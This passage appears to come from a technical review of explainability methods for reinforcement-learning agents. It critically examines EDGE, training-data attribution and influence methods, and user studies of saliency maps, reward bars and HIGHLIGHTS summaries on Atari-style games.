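The cause of a result can lie in the episode or in the training. In the corridor example, an agent that starts in A, steps right twice and takes the large prize gets that result mainly because of its first step, where a wrong choice would have lost the most reward. But it learned to step right from A because, in earlier games, it had reached C and received a reward of 10. We can test the first kind of cause by forcing a different action in A. To test the second, we have to change the agent's past experience and train it again, or estimate what would have happened if we had.

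### EDGE

EDGE, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *EDGE*, looks for the steps that decided an episode. It uses only the recorded states, actions and final rewards, so it works for any agent. From many recorded episodes, it learns to predict the final reward in three stages:

1. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, turns each state and action into a list of numbers.
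2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, converts each list into a single number fₜ. It takes into account how similar the time steps are and how similar the whole episodes are.
3. A weighted sum of these numbers predicts the result: ŷ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T.

The steps with the largest weights count as the most important. Suppose an episode has three steps with outputs of 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5, and the weights are 0.1, 2.0 and 0.4. The prediction is 0.02 + 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.82, and the second step is the most important.

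In the main version, the weights are the same for every episode, so w₃₀ applies to the 30th step of every game, whatever is happening then. This makes sense only if the games reach similar situations at roughly the same step. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the important ones. They also describe a variant that computes new weights for each episode.

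An exact calculation would take time proportional to the cube of the total number of time steps. For 1,000 games of 200 steps each, that is about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations. Guo and colleagues avoid this by summarising the data with a much smaller set of representative points, and they report that training takes only slightly longer than with existing methods.

EDGE was tested on Atari Pong and two simulated contests between robots, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. The robots have continuous controls, which a standard DQN cannot handle, and the main text describes the Pong agent as well trained without naming its algorithm. The results are therefore evidence about EDGE but not specifically about DQNs.

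The fidelity test takes the longest unbroken run of steps among those that EDGE marks as important. It replays the episode up to that run, substitutes random actions during it, and then lets the agent finish the game. The score is

log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

where l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in the final reward and d_max the largest possible change. Lower is better, and EDGE had the best scores in all three games. The score favours short runs, however. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a run of 30 that changes the reward by half the maximum scores the same as a single step that changes it by less than 2%. Reporting the change for runs of a fixed length would be clearer.

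A second test does use a fixed number of steps. Guo and colleagues found the 30 steps that were most often important across 2,000 winning episodes, then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in new games. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points, for EDGE and four other ways of finding important steps:

| Method | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
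|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | −65.5 | −35.1 | −43.5 |
| Attention | −25.3 | −33.9 | −41.2 |
| Saliency | −30.3 | −29.3 | −37.9 |
| Rationale network | −29.2 | −30.0 | −7.1 |
| RUDDER | −19.9 | −32.5 | −21.8 |

In Pong, EDGE clearly found more important steps than the other methods did. In the robot contests, its lead over the next best method was smaller than the variation between runs. A set of 30 randomly chosen steps would be a useful control, since random actions at any point can lose a game of Pong. With a DQN, the 30 steps with the highest average state importance would also be worth testing, since finding them requires no additional model.

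A step can predict the outcome of a game without causing it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marks the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. That is probably true, but the mistake that put it out of position came earlier. To find that mistake, one can return to successively earlier steps, try the other actions at each, and note the last step at which one of them would have prevented the loss.

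Guo and colleagues used a similar method to repair the agents. They replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at the five most important consecutive steps. If the actions led to a win, they stored them for the agent to use in matching states. The win rate rose by 2.8 points in Pong and by 2.9 and 1.2 in the other games. These gains are small, perhaps because the agents rarely returned to exactly the same states, or because some of the marked steps came too late.

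### Retraining without part of the data

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, trace a decision to the training data behind it. They work in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never plays during training. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Turn each training trajectory into a list of numbers with a sequence model.
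2. Cluster the lists, so that each cluster contains similar behaviour.
3. Summarise the whole dataset, and the dataset without each cluster, as one list each.
4. Train a new agent on each reduced dataset, with all other settings unchanged.
5. For the decision in question, find the new agents whose actions differ most from the original. Among these, choose the one whose dataset changed least, and attribute the decision to the missing cluster.

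Suppose the original agent moves left. An agent trained without cluster A also moves left, but agents trained without B or without C move right. If removing B changes the dataset's summary by 0.2 and removing C changes it by 0.9, the method attributes the decision to B, because removing B is the smallest change to the data that alters the action.

In a gridworld with 60 trajectories in ten clusters, removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of states. Some decisions depended on trajectories that never came near the state in question, as expected from the Bellman equation.

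The Seaquest results are much harder to interpret. The data consisted of 717 trajectories, which Deshmukh and colleagues cut into pieces of 30 steps and grouped into eight clusters. The main agent was Discrete SAC, which learns a policy alongside its Q-values. These are four of the eight clusters:

| Cluster removed | Estimated value at the start (originally 86.0) | Actions changed | Change in the dataset | Decisions attributed to it |
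|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: submarine bursts | 87.3 | 92.5% | 0.20 | 31.5% |
| 7: fighting at the surface | 89.2 | 92.5% | 0.31 | 25.8% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92.5% | 0.48 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94.0% | 0.90 | 3.2% |

Two agents that chose uniformly among Seaquest's 18 actions would differ in 94% of states, so the retrained agents agreed with the original barely more often than chance, whichever cluster was removed. The experiment lacked a control, such as removing a random set of trajectories of the same size or retraining on all the data with a different random seed. If that also changed about 92% of the actions, the changes could not be attributed to the contents of a cluster.

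The attributions don't measure how much each cluster mattered overall. Removing cluster 3 lowered the estimated value from 86.0 to 3.0, yet the cluster received only 3.2% of the attributions. The rule favours clusters whose removal changes the dataset least. Even so, the published shares are puzzling. If two actions count only as the same or different, cluster 5 should receive every decision that its removal changes, or about 92% of decisions. The calculation must have used some other distance between actions or a different set of states.

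In their reproducibility study of *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) list among the original paper's main claims that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the initial state. The original paper's figures contradict this for clusters 5 and 7. The values are also the agents' own estimates rather than scores from play, so overestimation could hide a real decline in performance.

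The closest evidence for DQNs comes from Discrete BCQ, a value-based method for fixed datasets. For Seaquest, Deshmukh and colleagues report that BCQ and SAC decisions depended on the clusters to a similar degree. But the share of changed actions is identical in the two tables for all eight clusters, which is very unlikely for agents trained with different algorithms. The dataset changes also match, as expected, because they don't depend on the agent, and these changes alone could produce similar attributions.

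For a BCQ agent in Breakout, the method attributed the most decisions to clusters that show losing a life and shots from the right-hand corner. Removing a cluster also changed 67% to 76% of actions here. For comparison, random choices among the four actions would differ in 75% of states.

This approach requires one complete retraining per cluster, which means eight for Seaquest and 11 for Breakout. Smaller clusters would give more precise explanations but need more retraining. Precision matters because a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours, as Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method divides offline trajectories into segments of behaviour and attributes actions to those segments.

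### The influence of single transitions

Gottesman and colleagues (2020) applied the same question to individual transitions, asking which recorded ones would most change the estimated value of a fixed policy if removed. Suppose the estimate for a state is the average of five recorded returns, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, which is 3. Removing the 11 lowers the estimate to 1, while removing one of the others raises it only to 3.5. An expert can then check whether the 11 was a rare success or a recording error.

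Gottesman and colleagues tested this on medical simulations and intensive-care records. They used simple value models, for which they could calculate a transition's influence exactly without retraining. Since the policy was fixed, removing a transition changed only the estimate of the policy's value. Removing one from a DQN's training data could also change the policy.

Retraining a DQN without each transition in turn would take a million training runs for a full replay memory. A cheaper estimate considers one update. With plain gradient descent, learning from transition i changes another Q-value by approximately

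ΔQ(s, a) ≈ η δᵢ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where η is the learning rate, δᵢ is the target minus the current Q-value, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. For the output weights, the product of the gradients is h(s) · h(sᵢ) if the two actions are the same and zero if they differ. So a transition has the most direct effect on states with similar activations in the last hidden layer. If η is 0.001, δᵢ is 1 and h(s) · h(sᵢ) is 10, the Q-value rises by 0.01 through these weights. Four such updates could close an action gap of 0.04.

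*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) applies a related method, TracIn, to PPO agents. PPO trains in rounds, each on a fixed batch of newly collected experience, and the method measures how each record in a batch affects either the agent's choice in a given state or its return. It measures influence only within a single round, because the updates in that round determine what data the agent collects next.

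Gradient-based scores need controls. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model and trained it with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without considering the behaviour, found the cause 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. This equalled or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. For a DQN, a similar control would rank transitions by the size of δᵢ alone. An influence method that does no better than this control has identified surprising transitions rather than those behind a particular decision.

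*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents PIToD, which estimates the influence of each stored experience without retraining the agent. It assigns each experience a random subset of the network's units, and only those units learn from it. Switching to the remaining units gives a version of the agent that has not learned directly from that experience, and the two versions can be compared. Hiraoka and colleagues used PIToD to find experiences that harmed underperforming agents. Removing the influence of those experiences significantly improved performance, which is good evidence that the estimates are useful. But PIToD has to run during training and uses its own form of policy iteration, so it can't explain a DQN that has already been trained.

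The separation is also incomplete because the removed experience may still affect the remaining units indirectly. It may have helped form the Q-values used in their training targets, and it may have influenced the later play they learn from.

### Data that the agent collects itself

Unlike an offline agent, a DQN has a policy that determines most of its training data. Suppose a DQN is learning the corridor by playing, and an experimenter deletes the first transition in which it took the large prize. If the agent is still exploring, it will soon find the prize again and end up with the same policy. The deleted transition then appears to have had no influence, even though transitions like it are the only reason the agent steps right from A.

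If exploration has almost stopped, the same deletion could leave the agent taking the small prize for the rest of training. The agent would then hardly ever return to C, so the training data would also lack thousands of later transitions. The deletion would have a large effect, but much of it would come from the loss of those later transitions.

An experimenter can record everything a DQN experiences during training, then train a new network on the same stream with some transitions left out. Because the rest of the data stays fixed, this isolates what the network learns from the omitted transitions. However, the new network never acts in the environment, so it may keep an overestimate that a DQN would correct by trying the action. The right baseline is therefore another network trained on the complete recording, rather than the original DQN.

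*RL-IF* (2026) takes the opposite approach and estimates how changing one sample affects later updates and data collection. This is closer to what people usually mean when they ask which experience made an agent behave as it does. However, the answer is less specific, because a sample can score highly by leading the agent to a useful part of the game, even if it didn't teach the agent what to do there.

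Experimenters have to separate the effect of any kind of removal from ordinary variation between training runs. Testing eight clusters with five random seeds each, plus five runs on the complete data, would require 45 training runs. A changed decision is evidence of a cluster's influence only if removing the cluster changes the decision more consistently than changing the seed does.

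## What people learn from the explanations

Even a faithful explanation of a DQN is of little use to someone who misreads it. User studies check for misreading by showing people explanations of an agent and then asking them questions about the agent.

### What the studies measure

The studies use five main measures of understanding:

- predicting the agent's next action
- choosing the better of two agents
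- identifying the agent's goal, or which rewards it prefers
- describing the agent's strategy
- rating one's own trust, confidence or satisfaction

When study participants predict what an agent will do, choose between agents or identify an agent's goal, researchers can check their answers against the agent itself. Researchers need a marking scheme to score participants' descriptions of an agent, and ratings have no right answer.

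Descriptions and ratings can therefore improve while the other scores stay the same. Someone who sees the paddle agent's Q-values split into bricks and lost lives could earn marks for writing that the agent weighs bricks against lost lives, which only repeats the labels. They still might not know whether the agent will move left or stay still. Ratings can rise because an explanation is clear, even if it contains little information. For example, "The agent is about to move left" is easy to understand, but agents with very different goals might all move left.

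### Spotting a planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people notice an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They trained two Breakout agents to imitate an expert, so neither learned Q-values. One agent's screen had "hint" pixels at the top that encoded the expert's most likely move, while the control agent's screen had random values there. Both agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

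They then showed 31 students videos of both agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Agent with hints | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Without the maps, 67.7% of the students thought the agent with hints mainly used the ball, but with them, the same percentage named the hint pixels.

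Every student saw the maps second, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents twice. A planted cue is also unusually easy to find, because it is separate from everything that matters in the game.

### Predicting the next action

Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict the moves of an object-aware double DQN in Ms. Pacman. Participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important move, then saw three still frames. Half saw ordinary screenshots and half saw object saliency maps. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the saliency group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference.

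The groups differed more on individual clips. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards ordinary pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly predicted that it would go down. Iyer and colleagues report significant differences on three of the ten clips, two in favour of the maps and one in favour of the screenshots. The smallest p-value was 0.007, so none of the three would pass the stricter threshold of 0.005 usual for ten separate tests. However, a single test across all the clips indicated that the effect of the maps varied from clip to clip (p = 0.005).

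The maps were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they replaced the screenshots, which show the walls and what each object is. Participants also found the maps hard to read. In another task, they judged whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just watched, and were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Iyer and colleagues also report a score of 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this pools all 40 people's answers to each clip, so it measures the group's combined judgment rather than how well a typical person reads a map.

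*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, shown as a bar for each reward type. The 124 participants were students with no training in AI. The agent played a small strategy game, choosing which of four objects to attack at each of 14 decisions. It was value-based but not a DQN. It learned with SARSA, which is related to Q-learning but estimates the value of the policy followed during training, including its random exploratory moves.

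Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. They predicted each action before seeing the explanation for it, so explanations could help only if participants had learned something about the agent from earlier ones. This is a harder test than that of Iyer and colleagues, who showed participants maps right up to the move in question.

None of the explanations consistently improved participants' predictions. At three decisions, the participants with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. Without an explanation, people could use a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. Some participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

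Explanations helped more when the agent's choice was surprising. At one decision, the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of saving a friendly unit from a tank. Only 19 participants predicted this attack correctly, and 68% of them had seen the reward bars. At another decision, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps to realise how much the agent's own health mattered.

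### Describing the strategy

At the end, the same participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005), although they had predicted some of the agent's actions worse. Seeing the reward bars also had a significant effect (p = 0.012), while the effect of the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

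The marking may account for part of this. One of the four main ideas, each worth 25% of the marks, was that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 participants who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the reward bars, which the researchers had introduced as the agent's prediction of its future score. Some of those 36 may simply have repeated what they had heard.

Other descriptions went beyond the labels. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies. During training, random moves had sometimes hit friendly units, and the SARSA values still included this risk after the random moves stopped. A DQN's training target assumes greedy play from the next state on, so a DQN should not learn this fault. The finding is still good evidence that reward bars can help people find errors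 in an agent's values, although most people who saw the bars did not mention this one.

### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. These agents, described earlier, use a linear Q-function and are not DQNs. Participants watched clips of two agents with the score hidden, chose one to play on their behalf, and received a small payment if they chose the better one. Forty people took part in one experiment and 48 in another.

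HIGHLIGHTS clips multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.38 in one experiment and 3.06 in the other, compared with randomly selected clips. If 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, multiplying the odds by 2.38 would raise that to 78%. The more varied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips multiplied the odds by 5.15, but they were significantly better than ordinary HIGHLIGHTS clips only when people compared the two weaker agents, the hardest pair to tell apart.

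Clips from the start of play gave the worst results and were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the weakest. Amir and Amir think this is because the best agent took more risks early on, which viewers mistook for poor play.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) repeated the idea with DQNs and added saliency maps. They trained three Ms. Pacman DQNs with different rewards: the usual score, power pills alone, and the usual score with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants compared the agents' performance, described each agent's strategy and picked the objects they thought were most important to its decisions.

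Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did significantly better on both the comparison and strategy tasks and were more satisfied. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that the maps helped people identify what information the agents used.

Huber and colleagues had to change how the algorithm chose its clips because two of their three DQNs clearly neglected some of the nine joystick positions, which made the lowest Q-values unreliable. They ranked states by action gap instead of state importance.

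Saliency maps helped people find the hint pixels but added little in most other tests. Much of the difference probably comes from what the tests asked. A map can show directly that an agent responds to the top of the screen, but predicting a move or comparing two agents' skill also requires knowing how the agent responds. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern with image classifiers in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their maps helped people learn which features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

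The video format may also have contributed. Huber and colleagues' DQNs chose an action only every fourth frame, so the video blended each decision's map into the next. Viewers also had to follow the game and the maps at the same time.

### Identifying preferences

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues used reward bars instead of saliency maps and still images instead of videos. Their agents were double DQNs with separate Q-values for each reward type. After screening, 127 people took part in a study of a highway-driving game and 159 in a study of Ms. Pacman. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

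The reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS clips improved it only in Ms. Pacman, and combining them with the bars was no better overall than using the bars with randomly chosen states. The combination looked more useful when an agent's preferences were close, as in these two cases:

| | Highway: speed over changing lanes | Ms. Pacman: blue ghosts over ordinary pills |
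|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33% of the time. No group did better than that in the Ms. Pacman case, so even the best explanation there did not make the preference clear.

The task also favoured the bars because they were labelled with the reward types named in the questions. A participant could often answer by finding the tallest bar, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. In Ms. Pacman, they determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. The highway result is stronger because they based the correct answers on the rewards they had set.

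These results fit with those of Anderson and colleagues, whose reward bars did not consistently improve predictions. Knowing that an agent prefers speed is not enough to predict whether it will accelerate when there is a car ahead.

### Identifying the goal

In their goal-identification study of October 2025, Towers and colleagues gave people four possible goals to choose from. An earlier survey, in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), had offered only two for a Pacman agent. Towers and colleagues trained a separate DQN for each goal:

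- eat dots, with a reward of 1 for each dot
- eat energy pills and ghosts, with a reward of 1 for each
- survive, with a reward of 0.5 at every step
- lose a life, with a reward of −0.5 at every step until it does

Each of the 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. One explanation was a video of a similar moment from the agent's training, and another summarized the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two, a sentence stating the agent's next action and a SARFA saliency map, explained only that action.

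| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants with three or four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 5 |
| Guessing | 25% | about 5 |

With 400 answers for each explanation, random guessing would usually score between 21% and 29%. People scored higher than that with the video and with the expected rewards, but they beat guessing for all four goals only with the video.

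Expected rewards helped participants mostly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, which they identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign alone. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

With the sentence about the next action, participants were right about the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they would have been right about 36% of the time even if the sentence had told them nothing, because they answered "survive" to 36% of all the questions with this explanation. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots.

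With the SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people thought mattered for a goal differed from those the network relied on. Also, the ghosts' positions matter as much for a DQN trained to lose a life as for one trained to survive, so their maps may look alike. The low score is therefore evidence that people couldn't infer the goal from the maps, but not that the maps were unfaithful.

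Even with the video, many people misidentified the agents' goals. For the agent that ate dots, they chose "energy pills and ghosts" 46 times and the correct answer 41 times. They also often chose "energy pills and ghosts" for the agent trying to lose a life, so their best result, 69.3% correct for the agent that did pursue pills and ghosts, is partly due to their preference for that answer.

The video's lead is good evidence that seeing an agent act over time helps people recognise its goal. It is weaker evidence for this way of choosing the clip, because the study had no randomly chosen clip for comparison. The HIGHLIGHTS results suggest that the choice of clip can matter, but they come from different tasks.

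### Confidence and accuracy

Participants in the goal study also rated their confidence in every answer. The table combines the two highest ratings as "confident" and the two lowest as "unconfident":

| Explanation | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 68% | 57% | 38% |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 35% |
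| Next action in words | 55% | 28% | 33% |
| SARFA map | 47% | 24% | 18% |

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the video explanation. When the explanation stated the next action in words, people were confident in more than half of their answers, but those answers were hardly better than guesses. Accuracy with this explanation stayed at about 29% across the three middle levels of confidence, although Towers and colleagues say it fell at each higher level. The apparent decline depends on nine answers at the lowest level and 48 at the highest.

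Ratings of the explanations were just as unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their understanding at 3.56 with the video and 3.50 with the next action in words, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. With the expected rewards, participants had the second-highest accuracy but gave the lowest rating, 3.01. This was probably the most technical explanation, since reading it requires some idea of what a reward is.

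Other studies found similar mismatches between how people felt and how well they performed. In Septon and colleagues' Ms. Pacman study, people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS clips were about as satisfied as those who saw reward bars, but much less accurate. Amir and Amir found that people were better at comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips, but no more confident. They suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

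Satisfaction and accuracy can also rise together, as they did with Huber and colleagues' HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. But they often don't, so a study that reports only satisfaction can't establish that people understood the agent.

### How far the results extend

All of these agents played small games, and the researchers usually varied the agents' rewards or training time to make them differ. Participants then chose from a short list that contained the right answer. Someone debugging a DQN has no such list, may face a fault nobody has thought of, and may have no second agent for comparison.

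The participants were also new to the agents. Half of those in the goal study finished within about 14 minutes, and some said that the task or the explanations confused them. The survey had no attention checks after the introduction, so careless answers may have lowered the scores. More practice might help. In the matching task of Iyer and colleagues, accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second, but Anderson and colleagues saw no such improvement over 14 decisions. These results don't measure how well an engineer would do after working with the same DQN for weeks.

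If each person sees several explanations, researchers can ask which they prefer, but what people learn from one explanation may help them with the next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) therefore reports one study in which 115 people each saw a single type of explanation, and another in which 49 people saw all the types. The goal study used only the second design, with the explanations in random order, so some participants may have recognised an agent's goal from a saliency map partly because they had already watched the videos.

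The researchers chose which explanations people saw and which questions they answered, but someone interpreting an agent can also choose a new state, compare the chosen action with a rejected one, or change the game. A study could give participants an explanation of a DQN, ask what the agent would do if a ghost moved to another corridor, and then move the ghost. This would test whether people can use the explanation in a new situation. A wrong prediction could mean that the participant misread the explanation or that the explanation was faulty. Asking participants what the explanation implies the agent would do would distinguish these two errors.
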